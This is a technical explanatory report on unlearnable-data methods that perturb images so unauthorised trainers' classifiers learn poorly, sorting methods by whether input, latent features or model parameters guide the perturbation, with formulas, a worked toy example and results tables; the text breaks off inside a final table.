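# Unlearnable-data methods classified by what guides the perturbation: input, latent features, model parameters, or several of these

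## What unlearnable data is and how it is made

Unlearnable data is training data that its owner has altered slightly before release, so that a model trained on it performs badly on unaltered data. An altered photograph looks like the original to a human viewer. The technique is a response to developers building training sets from material copied from the web, usually without giving a say to the people who made it or appear in it. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that collected more than three billion face images for commercial face recognition without anyone's consent.

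Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) named the technique in *Unlearnable Examples*. They altered every training picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a common image network, ResNet-18, on them. The network then classified 16.42% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 94.95% when trained on the original pictures and 10% for blind guessing. Other authors call such methods availability attacks or availability poisoning, names that reflect the viewpoint of whoever wanted to train the model. Dozens of methods followed, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, sorted them by data type, task and technical intention, among other things. The methods can also be classified by their guidance, the information used to design the alteration: the input, the latent features, the model parameters, or several of these.

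Unlearnable data acts on training, unlike an adversarial attack, which alters an input at test time to fool a trained model. It is meant to keep a model from learning from the data at all, while machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen data from a model that has already learned from it.

### The protector and the unauthorised trainer

A protector alters data before releasing them, and an unauthorised trainer collects them and trains a model on them. Huang and colleagues assume that the protector has full control over its own data before release, but cannot interfere with the training, does not have the rest of the trainer's dataset, and cannot revise the alteration later.

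Once somebody has copied a picture, the protector cannot change that copy, while the trainer can wait for better tools. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) shows how this undermined two programs that alter portraits before upload. Fawkes, released in July 2020, no longer worked against a face-recognition model that appeared in March 2021. LowKey, released in January 2021, failed against a recogniser built on CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released the same month. Both programs protect individual faces, which is a narrower job than spoiling a whole training set, but in both settings the trainer acts after the protector.

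In the threat model of *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the trainer controls the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure, and may use augmentation, which means training on cropped, flipped or otherwise varied copies of each picture. The starting weights alone can determine how well the protection works. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures with the kind of alteration that Huang and colleagues introduced. The network reached 16.42% accuracy on unaltered test pictures when it started from random weights, and 61.82% when it started from weights trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. The same pretrained network reached 84.10% when trained on clean data. As the researchers replaced the pretrained layers one after another with random ones, the accuracy fell step by step. Evidently, a network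 that already has useful features for objects depends less on what the protector added.

All these comparisons use clean test accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered test data of a model trained on altered data. Lower accuracy means stronger protection. When the trainer also has clean pictures, however, accuracy can be high even if the altered pictures contribute little. Huang and colleagues altered 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set, left 20% unaltered, and got a clean test accuracy of 86.85%. A model trained on the clean 20% alone reached 84.30%, so the altered pictures had added only about two and a half points. When they altered only the bird pictures, the model misclassified most test birds but handled the other nine classes much as before. Someone who protects a small share of the data can therefore hope to make that share useless, but cannot expect to ruin the model.

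### One image through a network

The categories in this report refer to stages inside a network, which are easiest to see by following one picture. The CIFAR-10 dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network's input is 3,072 numbers.

The rest of the explanation uses a small network from *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) as its example. It is a ResNet, like ResNet-18, and has 174,128 adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters and written together as θ. Its layers apply small filters to the picture in sequence, each passing its output to the next. Twice along the way, the grid shrinks to half its width and height. Near the end, the network averages each channel over the grid, which leaves a vector of 64 numbers. These numbers are latent features. They no longer correspond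 to pixels, and pictures that the network treats as similar have similar vectors. Earlier layers also produce latent features, but methods that use latent features often take this last vector.

A final layer turns the 64 features into a score for each of the ten classes, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training then compares these probabilities with the correct label, usually with the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct class. If the picture shows a frog and the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If the probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

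The loss determines how far the weights move. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives, the slope of the loss with respect to each class score is the predicted probability minus the true value, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. For the frog score that gives −0.8 in the first case and −0.1 in the second. Backpropagation carries these slopes back through the layers to every weight, and the weights take a small step downhill:

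$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

Here η is the step size and ∇θ𝓛 is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. A picture with almost no loss hardly changes the weights.

The calculation can continue past the weights to the pixels, giving the slope of the loss with respect to each of the 3,072 input numbers. A trainer doesn't need these slopes, but a protector can use them to change the picture while holding the weights fixed.

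### The two-level problem

Call the change to the *i*-th picture δᵢ, its perturbation, and the whole set of changes δ. The protector wants a δ such that whoever trains on the altered pictures ends up with a model that does badly on clean ones. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, write this down as an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y)\big]$$

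$$\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i)\quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The second line is the inner level, where the trainer uses the altered pictures xᵢ + δᵢ and their correct labels yᵢ to find weights that make the training loss small. These weights are written θ(δ) because they depend on δ. The first line is the outer level, where the protector picks δ so that these weights produce a large loss on clean pictures x from the distribution 𝒟. The last condition keeps each change within the budget ε.

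The problem is difficult because θ(δ) is the result of an entire training run. To learn which way to move a single pixel, the protector would have to train a network to the end, differentiate backwards through every weight update, take one small step on δ and start again. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of updates at roughly 100,000 in its CIFAR-10 setting. For simple models, the inner level can be solved exactly, and early work on data poisoning relied on this, according to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). This is not possible for deep networks. The general two-level problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time, and *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) notes that this holds even when the outer objective is linear and the inner one quadratic.

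Even an exact solution would cover only the one training process in the formula, and the protector does not know which process the trainer will use. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal, which is that for every learning algorithm the trainer might pick, the model's performance should, with high probability, stay below a low level. Protectors cannot test every algorithm, so in practice they test a handful of networks and hope that the rest behave alike.

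### Surrogates and approximations

The trainer's model does not exist yet when the protector releases the data, so the protector computes δ on its own surrogate model. For images, this is often a ResNet-18. In *TextCloak* (2026), a method against unauthorised fine-tuning of language models, the protector uses openly available language models as surrogates and simulates the trainer's fine-tuning on a small clean dataset.

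*MetaPoison* keeps both levels of the problem but approximates the inner one by shortening it. It follows the surrogate's training for only two updates, measures the outer loss, and adjusts the perturbation accordingly. Its aim was narrower than unlearnability, since it sought to have one chosen test picture misclassified, but the structure is the same. With a single surrogate, the perturbations fitted that network's weights at that point in training and did not work on newly initialised networks. *MetaPoison* therefore used 24 surrogates at different stages of training and restarted each one when its training ended. Perturbing 500 pictures, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, took about six hours on one GPU.

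Most methods go further and replace the outer objective with one that is easier to compute. Error-minimising noise, for example, lowers the training loss until little remains to be learned. Its inventors describe the procedure as two-level, but *When Priors Backfire* points out that it alternates between two minimisations of the same loss. The calculation no longer includes the loss on clean data, which was the purpose of the outer level, so experiments must show afterwards whether clean test accuracy falls. Methods with the same goal can therefore optimise very different quantities, which makes it possible to classify them by what guides the perturbation.

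### Budget, and one perturbation per sample or per class

The budget is the largest change the protector allows. The usual choice for images is ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm, the ‖·‖∞ of the formula. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each of the 3,072 numbers can change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. After each optimisation step, the protector clips any change that exceeds the budget. Researchers treat changes of this size as invisible, a convention borrowed from work on adversarial attacks.

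The size of a perturbation alone does little to make data unlearnable. Fowl and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with random noise at ε = 8/255 and still got a clean test accuracy of 90.52%. Optimised perturbations of the same size reduced it to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. At ε = 4/255, accuracy was 40.14%, so making the changes less visible can greatly weaken the protection.

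A perturbation can be sample-wise, with a separate δᵢ for each picture, or class-wise, with one pattern shared by all pictures of a class. CIFAR-10 would need 50,000 sample-wise patterns or ten class-wise ones. Huang and colleagues made both kinds with a ResNet-18 surrogate, then trained four networks on the perturbed pictures. On clean data, all four reached between 91% and about 95% accuracy.

| Network the trainer used | Clean test accuracy, sample-wise (%) | Clean test accuracy, class-wise (%) |
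|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 29.00 | 16.93 |
| ResNet-18 (same as surrogate) | 19.93 | 16.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.89 | 13.45 |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.25 | 14.71 |

The perturbations transferred well to networks that differed from the surrogate, though least well to VGG-11. Class-wise patterns consistently protected better and take less computation to make. But Yu and colleagues observe that a trainer who obtains the leaked original of one protected picture can work out the shared pattern and subtract it from the other pictures that carry it.

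### Shortcuts and adversarial training

Faint patterns are commonly thought to outweigh a picture's visible content because they are easier to learn. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word shortcut for a decision rule that scores well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Their example is a network that recognises cows by the grass under them and misses a cow on a beach. In unlearnable data, a shortcut is an easy pattern that the protector adds to the training data. It predicts the training label but is absent from clean data, so a network that relies on it fails even on ordinary tests.

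Yu and colleagues looked for such patterns directly. They took the perturbations from five attacks, without the pictures, gave each one the label of its picture, and fitted a linear model to them. A linear model has no hidden layers and can learn only very simple rules, yet it classified 91.5% of one set correctly and 100% of each of the other four. The same kind of model classified only 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. They then added simple, linearly separable patterns to pictures, and these protected the pictures about as well as optimised perturbations did. This is good evidence that a simple pattern is enough to spoil training, but weaker evidence that every method works this way, because they examined only five attacks.

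If small patterns cause the damage, a trainer can try to make the model insensitive to small patterns. Adversarial training does this. At each step it looks for a small change *r* to each training picture that raises the model's loss, and then updates the weights on the changed picture:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|r_i\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i+r_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

The radius ρ is the trainer's own limit on the size of *rᵢ*. Fowl and colleagues stress that training with these perturbations differs from training on unlearnable data, though both use perturbed pictures. A model can simply fit the protector's δᵢ because it stays fixed, but *rᵢ* changes as the model changes, so the model has to classify correctly everywhere within a small region around each picture.

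Huang and colleagues found that their noise held up much worse against adversarial training than against augmentation. The best of four augmentation techniques brought clean test accuracy back to 58.51%, while adversarial training brought it to about 79%, even when the protector was allowed slightly stronger noise. Part of the remaining gap to 95% comes from adversarial training itself, which usually lowers accuracy on clean data too. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) attributes the noise's weakness to how the training loss behaves around the altered picture. Error-minimising noise makes the loss small at the picture itself, but a further small change can raise it sharply again, which lets the model resume learning.

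## The four classes and how to tell them apart

Li and colleagues divide the methods into direct input perturbation, feature-guided perturbation, parameter-guided perturbation and hybrid-guided perturbation. In all four classes, the protector alters the picture, not the trainer's features or weights, which do not exist yet when the protector releases the data. The classes differ in what the protector computes to decide which pixels to raise and which to lower. The terms input-guided, latent-guided, parameter-guided and hybrid-guided make this clearer than the original names, which could suggest that the protector alters a different thing in each class.

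In the small network from the previous section, δ consists of 3,072 numbers in all four classes. An input-guided protector chooses them using a single number, the task loss on the altered picture. The task loss measures how badly the network does the job it is training for, and for classification it is usually the cross-entropy. Some input-guided protectors instead use no network and write a pattern directly into the picture. A latent-guided protector uses the vector of 64 features and tries to move it to an unhelpful position. A parameter-guided protector uses the 174,128 weights, or the equally long gradient that would update them. A hybrid-guided protector combines quantities from at least two of these sources.

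Li and colleagues place nine of the image classification methods they discuss in the input class, five in the latent class, five in the parameter class and one in the hybrid class. Checking these placements requires a criterion, and the obvious place to look is the general formula they give for each class.

### The general formulas

In all four formulas, the protector looks for the δ that minimises a loss 𝓛 while staying within the budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

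| Class | Name used by Li and colleagues | Quantity to minimise over δ |
|---|---|---|
| Input-guided | Direct input perturbation | 𝓛(f(x + δ; θ), y) |
| Latent-guided | Feature-guided perturbation | 𝓛(f(x + δ; θ), φ, y) |
| Parameter-guided | Parameter-guided perturbation | 𝓛(f(x + δ; θ), θ, y) |
| Hybrid-guided | Hybrid-guided perturbation | 𝓛(f(x + δ; θ), φ, θ, y) |

Here φ is the feature extractor, the part of the network that turns a picture into latent features.

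Every row contains the sum x + δ, and the rows differ only in whether the arguments also include φ, θ or both. These additions carry little information, because the weights θ are already inside *f* and φ is a part of *f*, so even the input-guided formula depends on both. Listing θ again implies that the loss uses the weights in some further way, but doesn't specify how. A protector who only minimises cross-entropy could fit into any of the four rows by ignoring the extra arguments.

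The descriptions in words are more helpful. For the latent class, Li and colleagues describe pushing pictures of the same class apart in feature space and pulling pictures of different classes together, although the distance ratio they print would do the opposite. But they also count class scores and predicted probabilities as latent information, and cross-entropy is computed from these. On a literal reading, the error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues, which the survey treats as input-guided, would therefore count as latent-guided too. The input-guided and latent-guided classes are distinct only if latent guidance means using a picture's position in the network's feature space, before the final layer turns the features into scores.

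### Two different gradients

The description of the parameter class has a more serious problem. Li and colleagues define the class by its use of weights, gradients and parameter distributions, but their formula uses ∇ₓ𝓛, the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. They say the protector makes this gradient large so that the trainer cannot compute useful weight updates, but those updates use ∇θ𝓛, the gradient with respect to the weights. The formula is also a minimisation, although they say the protector makes the gradient large.

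Nor can the use of ∇ₓ𝓛 distinguish parameter guidance from input guidance, because input-guided methods rely on it all the time. Huang and colleagues make sample-wise noise by repeating this step:

$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x'_t-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(f(x'_t;\theta),y))\big)$$

At step *t*, the protector keeps only the sign of each slope, so every pixel value of the altered picture x′ₜ moves by the same small amount α in the direction that lowers the loss. The projection Π then clips the changes to keep them within the budget.

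The other classes can use the same step with a different quantity in place of 𝓛. A latent-guided protector can use a distance between feature vectors. A parameter-guided protector can use some function of ∇θ𝓛, which means differentiating twice, first with respect to the weights and then with respect to the pixels. In every case, the protector ends by taking the gradient of the guiding quantity with respect to the pixels, since the pixels are the only thing it can change.

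### Deleting the task loss

One practical way to classify a method is to remove the task loss from the objective that the protector optimises over δ and see which quantity still guides δ.

A method is input-guided if its perturbation comes only from the task loss or from a pattern that the protector chose without a network. It is latent-guided if the objective uses positions of internal features or distances among them. It is parameter-guided if the objective uses weights, gradients with respect to weights, or the path that the weights take during training. A method is hybrid-guided if its full objective has terms from at least two of these spaces. Because the task loss counts as input guidance, adding a feature term or a weight term to it makes the method hybrid-guided.

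The test applies only to the choice of δ. Many protectors also train the surrogate, usually by minimising the task loss, whatever guides the perturbation. The alternating method of Huang and colleagues is input-guided because its noise updates use only the task loss. Changing the surrogate's weights between those updates does not make it parameter-guided.

*Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) is a clear case of latent guidance. It first sorts the pictures into groups by their features in a surrogate network. For each group, it then trains a second network, called a generator, to produce one shared perturbation that moves the group's features towards the centre of a wrong group. The objective for δ is a distance between features, with no task loss to delete. It also contains no labels, which matters in practice because a trainer may label the pictures differently from the protector, for instance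 as "animal" where the protector had "cat". Noise that lowers the loss for one set of labels may not work for another.

The test should remove the task loss only where its own value is minimised or maximised, not where it appears only inside a gradient. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, start from a network trained on clean pictures and compute two gradients with respect to its weights: the gradient a trainer would get from the altered pictures, and the gradient of a reversed loss on the clean pictures. This reversed loss falls when the network gives the correct class a lower probability. They choose δ to make the two gradients point in the same direction, so that training on the altered pictures makes the model worse on clean ones. The task loss appears in this objective only inside a gradient, and deleting it there would erase the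 whole method. When it is kept, the comparison of weight gradients remains, so the method is parameter-guided.

*Ungeneralizable Examples* (Ye and Wang, 2024) is the hybrid case. The protector wants one authorised network to learn from the data while all others fail. The objective is a weighted sum in which one term compares the weight gradients that the authorised network gets from the original and altered pictures, and another pushes the altered pictures away from the originals in CLIP's feature space. A third term, meant to stop others from copying what the authorised network has learned, contains a task loss. Without that loss, both weight gradients and features still guide δ.

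Ye and Wang's method is also the only one that Li and colleagues place in the hybrid class, so their general case for hybrids seems to have little support. They expect a combination to be harder to learn from because it disturbs both the features and the training process. But the gradient term in Ye and Wang's method is meant to keep the data learnable for the authorised network. Perturbations guided by the same information can therefore have different aims.

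Applying the test strictly moves some methods out of their class in the survey. Guidance is also only one possible basis for sorting. Zhang and colleagues, for example, group methods as error-based, distribution-based or representation-based.

### One step on a two-number picture

A small example with invented numbers shows how guidance changes the direction in which the perturbation δ moves. It is not evidence about which class protects data better.

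The "picture" has two pixel values, x = (1, 1), and the label +1. The surrogate is a linear model whose weights stay frozen:

$$h=(x_1,\,2x_2),\qquad s=0.2\,h_1-0.1\,h_2,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\log(1+e^{-s})$$

The two numbers in *h* are the latent features. The model predicts +1 when the score *s* is positive and −1 when it is negative. The last formula is the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, for the label +1. At the start, h = (1, 2) and s = 0, so the model gives both classes equal probability and the loss is 0.693.

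*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* uses only simple linear surrogates to create its perturbations, and these perturbations work as well as or better than those of existing surrogate-based methods.

The protector takes one signed step of 0.1, as in Huang and colleagues' formula. This moves each pixel value up or down by 0.1, in whichever direction reduces the chosen quantity.

**Input guidance.** The protector wants to lower the task loss. In terms of the pixels, the score is s = 0.2x₁ − 0.2x₂. At s = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is −0.5, so its slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are −0.1 and +0.1. Moving the pixels against these slopes gives δ = (+0.1, −0.1), which raises the score to 0.04 and lowers the loss to 0.673.

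**Latent guidance.** The protector moves the features towards the centre of the wrong class, h = (0, 3). The squared distance to this point is (1 − 0)² + (2 − 3)² = 2. Its slopes with respect to the pixels are +2 and −4. The second is larger in magnitude because the model doubles x₂. The step is therefore δ = (−0.1, +0.1), which moves the features to (0.9, 2.2) and reduces the squared distance to 1.45.

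**Parameter guidance.** The protector wants to shrink the gradient with which a trainer would update the two score weights, 0.2 and −0.1. This is the idea of TensorClog, a method from 2019 that, as Fowl and colleagues describe it, makes training gradients vanish so that a network cannot train properly on the data. For the logistic loss, the gradient on the score weights and its length are

$$\nabla_w\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{s}}\,h,\qquad \|\nabla_w\mathcal{L}\|=\frac{\|h\|}{1+e^{s}}$$

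At the start, the gradient is (−0.5, −1) and its length is 1.118. The length's slopes with respect to the pixels are about 0.112 and 1.006. Both are positive, so both pixels decrease and δ = (−0.1, −0.1). The features become (0.9, 1.8), and the length falls to 1.006.

Each of the three steps can also be judged by the quantities that guided the other two:

| Guidance | δ | Task loss | Squared distance to wrong centre | Length of weight gradient |
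|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original picture) | (0, 0) | 0.693 | 2.00 | 1.118 |
| Input | (+0.1, −0.1) | 0.673 | 2.65 | 1.034 |
| Latent | (−0.1, +0.1) | 0.713 | 1.45 | 1.212 |
| Parameter | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.693 | 2.25 | 1.006 |

The input-guided step also shortens the weight gradient, so the effects of the two kinds of guidance partly overlap. The parameter-guided step shortens it further without changing the loss, because it changes both pixels by the same amount and the score depends only on their difference. A smaller weight update therefore doesn't require a smaller loss.

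The latent-guided step raises the loss because it moves towards the other class's centre. An input-guided protector trying to maximise the task loss would take the same step. Both would release the picture (0.9, 1.1), so nobody could tell from the picture alone which type of method was used.

The example also shows why the choice of gradient matters. Suppose a protector follows the survey's description of parameter guidance literally and makes ∇ₓ𝓛 as large as possible. In this model, that requires a lower score, so the step is again (−0.1, +0.1). The length of ∇ₓ𝓛 grows slightly, from 0.141 to 0.144, but the weight gradient also grows, from 1.118 to 1.212. The trainer's next update would therefore be larger, although the protector wanted to stall training.

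**Hybrid guidance.** A hybrid protector could minimise the squared distance plus λ times the length of the weight gradient, where λ sets the importance of the second term. The slopes with respect to the two pixels are then

$$2+0.112\,\lambda\qquad\text{and}\qquad -4+1.006\,\lambda$$

The slope for x₁ is positive for every λ ≥ 0, so x₁ always moves down. The slope for x₂ changes sign near λ = 4. Below that value, the step is (−0.1, +0.1), as with latent guidance alone. Above it, the step is (−0.1, −0.1), as with parameter guidance alone.

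The switch is abrupt because the signed step ignores the size of a slope. At λ = 3, the gradient term cancels about three quarters of the distance term's pull on x₂, yet the protector releases the same picture as under purely latent guidance. An objective can thus contain terms from two spaces while only one affects the result. In a real picture, each of the thousands of pixel values would have its own switching point, if any, so raising λ would switch pixels from one term to the other gradually. The weights in an objective such as Ye and Wang's therefore help determine how much each kind of guidance contributes to the final perturbation.

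## Input guidance with a surrogate network

The simplest way to use a network as a guide is to change a picture until the network's task loss falls or rises, either of which ruins training. Most later methods in this group lower the loss, as the first one did, but change either how the surrogate is trained or what kind of alteration is allowed.

### Error-minimising noise, step by step

Huang and colleagues write error-minimising noise, or EM, as two nested minimisations of the same loss:

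$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the surrogate's weights. The protector solves neither level completely but alternates between them. For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, one round goes as follows:

1. The protector updates the surrogate's weights ten times, each time on a new batch of altered pictures.
2. It freezes the weights and goes through the whole training set. For each picture, it takes 20 signed steps of size ε/10 that lower the loss, and clips the result to the budget.
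3. It counts how many altered training pictures the surrogate still misclassifies. If the share is below 1%, it stops. Otherwise it starts another round.

Twenty steps of ε/10 add up to 2ε, so a pixel value can move across its whole allowed range in one round. The class-wise version takes only one step per picture, because more steps would fit the shared pattern too closely to individual pictures. It uses 20% of the training data and stops at an error rate of 10%.

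Huang and colleagues say that the surrogate should get few updates, presumably because updating the weights and optimising the noise both lower the same loss. A surrogate trained for long would learn to recognise the objects in the images, which would leave little loss for the noise to reduce.

The stopping rule depends only on the surrogate's errors on altered pictures, so meeting it does not guarantee protection.

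### Why a tiny loss blocks learning

If the noise raises the surrogate's probability for "frog" to 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and its slope with respect to the frog score is −0.01, compared with −0.8 at a probability of 0.2. The training signal from this picture is then one-eightieth as strong, which is what Huang and colleagues mean by "nothing" left to learn.

The trainer, however, starts with a new network instead of the surrogate. Its random weights give each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so its loss is about 2.3 and its first updates are large. The noise protects the picture only if the new network learns it as a shortcut before learning to recognize the frog. Once the network has learned the noise, the frog has little further influence on the weights.

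One experiment suggests that the noise can displace what a network has already learned. Huang and colleagues took altered ship pictures from CIFAR-10 and added them as an extra class to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Early in training, the network recognised about 60% of clean ships, but by the end it failed on them. Small updates alone would not have erased what it learned early on, so the network probably came to rely on the noise instead.

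Huang and colleagues explain class-wise noise in this way, since every image in a class carries the same pattern. They see no explicit link between sample-wise noise and the label, and argue that the network ignores images with a low loss. But Yu and colleagues' linear models could predict labels from perturbations alone, so sample-wise noise probably contains a label pattern too.

EM also worked beyond CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, sample-wise noise at ε = 8/255 reduced ResNet-18's clean test accuracy from 70.96% to 14.81%. On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 16/255, accuracy fell from 60.42% to 12.20%. Class-wise noise reduced accuracy to below 4% on both datasets.

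The protector can also make the noise from other data. Huang and colleagues matched CIFAR-10 classes to similar-looking ImageNet classes, such as horse to zebra, and the resulting noise reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to around 10%. In a face-recognition test, they protected 50 people with noise made from pictures of 100 others. The trained network identified the 50 in 16% of clean pictures and everyone else in 86%. It was still fairly good at telling whether two pictures showed the same protected person, because it had learned good facial features from 10,525 unprotected people.

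The 79% accuracy after adversarial training, mentioned earlier, was for noise at 24/255. At the usual 8/255, adversarial training brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back to about 85%.

### Error-maximising noise

Fowl and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, reverse the sign. The protector first trains a surrogate on clean pictures, fixes its weights θ\*, and then looks for changes that raise its loss:

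$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i)$$

The results are ordinary adversarial examples, which the protector releases as training data with their original labels. Because the surrogate no longer changes, the protector can perturb each picture separately. Fowl and colleagues see this as an advantage for a social media company, which receives its pictures over time rather than all at once.

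A class-targeted variant assigns a wrong label g(y) to each class and lowers the loss for that label:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i))$$

For example, all dog images might be moved towards the "cat" class. Later papers call this targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP). Zhang and colleagues classify it as error-maximising, even though its formula minimises a loss, because a lower loss for the wrong label means more classification errors.

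Both versions take 250 steps per picture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the untargeted version produced the 6.25% accuracy reported above, and the targeted one 7.25%. The choice matters more on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Clean data gave 66.56% accuracy there, untargeted noise 36.63% and targeted noise 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that untargeted attacks push most pictures towards a few classes, so the added features hardly help a network predict the label and it ignores them.

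Huang and colleagues had already tried sample-wise error-maximising noise and found that it did not stop a network from learning. They used 20 steps, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250 and also applied data augmentation while making the noise, which may explain the different outcomes. The ranking of error-minimising and error-maximising noise also depends on the implementation. Fowl and colleagues measured 19.85% for EM on CIFAR-10, far above their own method, but *Robust Unlearnable Examples* reports 13.20% for EM and 22.51% for TAP. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) found error-maximising noise less effective when the trainer stopped after fewer passes through the data. Researchers were still re-testing both methods in 2026.

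### How opposite signs can both ruin training

A network can learn a lot from error-maximising noise. In Fowl and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of the altered training pictures but only 6.16% of the same pictures without the noise.

"Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons" explains TAP's effect by the features the surrogate learns from clean pictures. Some of these features are faint but really do distinguish cats from dogs. TAP adds cat features to pictures of dogs and keeps the label "dog". A new network trained on these pictures associates cat features with "dog", so it labels clean cats as dogs.

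Two experiments support this account. The trained networks confused exactly the classes that the protector had paired. Fowl and colleagues also relabelled the altered pictures with the classes the surrogate assigned to them, so that a dog with cat features was labelled a cat. This raised accuracy on clean test pictures from 6.25% to 75.69%. The noise must therefore contain real information about the classes, attached to the wrong labels. A trainer could not easily relabel the pictures this way, because doing so requires the protector's surrogate, and training such a surrogate requires the clean data.

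Unlike TAP, EM needs no wrong class. Its surrogate trains on altered pictures from the start, so the features it associates with "frog" consist largely of the noise, which clean frog pictures lack. A network trained on EM data thus relies on patterns that are missing at test time, and its predictions amount to guesses. With TAP data, the features the network relies on do appear in clean pictures, but in those of the wrong class, so it makes systematic mistakes. This would explain why TAP can push accuracy on CIFAR-10 below the 10% expected from random guessing, while EM usually stays above it.

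The effect of raising or lowering the loss therefore depends on the surrogate. If the protector lowered the loss of a surrogate trained on clean data, the perturbation would add real frog features to pictures of frogs, which should interfere much less with a network's training.

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) notes that adversarial training can remove either kind of noise. On Fowl and colleagues' targeted noise, adversarial training raised accuracy to 83.01%, while none of the six other defences they tried got it above 24.61%.

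### REM: preparing for adversarial training

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* builds the trainer's countermeasure into the objective. The result is robust error-minimising noise, or REM:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\ \max_{\|r_i\|_\infty\le\rho}\mathcal{L}(f(t(x_i+\delta_i)+r_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

In the formula, *t* is a random crop or flip, and *rᵢ* is the small change that raises the loss most, as in adversarial training. The protector chooses δᵢ to keep the loss low on average even after both changes. The surrogate then trains on pictures that contain all three changes.

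REM depends on its random crops and flips. Against adversarial training at ρ = 4/255 on CIFAR-10, REM with them limited ResNet-18's accuracy to 48.16%. Without them, accuracy was 89.41%, almost the same as the 89.51% that adversarial training reaches on clean images.

The extra maximisation makes REM slow. For every batch, the protector takes ten steps on δ. Each step averages over five random transformations, and each transformation needs its own ten-step search for *r*. With the weight update, this comes to about 560 gradient computations per batch, compared with 11 for EM in the same implementation. On CIFAR-10, EM takes 0.4 hours and REM takes 22.6 hours, which fits these counts.

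REM also relies on an assumption about the radius the trainer will use for adversarial training. Noise prepared for a radius of 2/255 allowed 75.14% accuracy when the trainer used 4/255. Preparing for the larger radius somewhat weakens protection against ordinary training, where accuracy reached 27.09%, about twice as high as with EM.

The protection also weakens when the trainer has some clean data. With 80% of the pictures protected and adversarial training at 4/255, the network reached 88.09% accuracy. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 79.41%, so adding the protected pictures raised accuracy by almost nine points.

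No additive noise can be expected to withstand a trainer whose radius ρ is at least as large as the budget ε. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023), prove this with a short argument. The trainer's search for the worst *r* then includes the choice r = −δ, which restores the clean picture:

$$\max_{\|r\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta+r;\theta),y)\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta-\delta;\theta),y)=\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),y)$$

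The loss that the trainer minimises is therefore at least as large as the loss on the clean picture, so if a network makes the training loss low, its clean loss must be low too. This holds however the protector chose δ, so the argument also covers latent and parameter guidance.

Liu and colleagues conclude that protection is infeasible in this case, which is slightly stronger than what they prove. The inequality concerns training images, and it helps the trainer only if adversarial training reaches a low loss, which gets harder as the radius grows. On clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy drops from 94.66% with ordinary training to 84.79% with adversarial training at a radius of 8/255.

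### SEM: the surrogate does most of the work

REM uses the worst-case change *r* twice, once when the protector updates the noise and once when it updates the surrogate. Liu and colleagues removed it from one update at a time to find out which use matters. They made each kind of noise on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and then trained ResNet-18 adversarially at 4/255:

| Where the protector uses worst-case changes | Time to make the noise | Clean test accuracy (%) |
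|---|---|---|
| Noise and surrogate (REM) | 22 hours | 46.72 |
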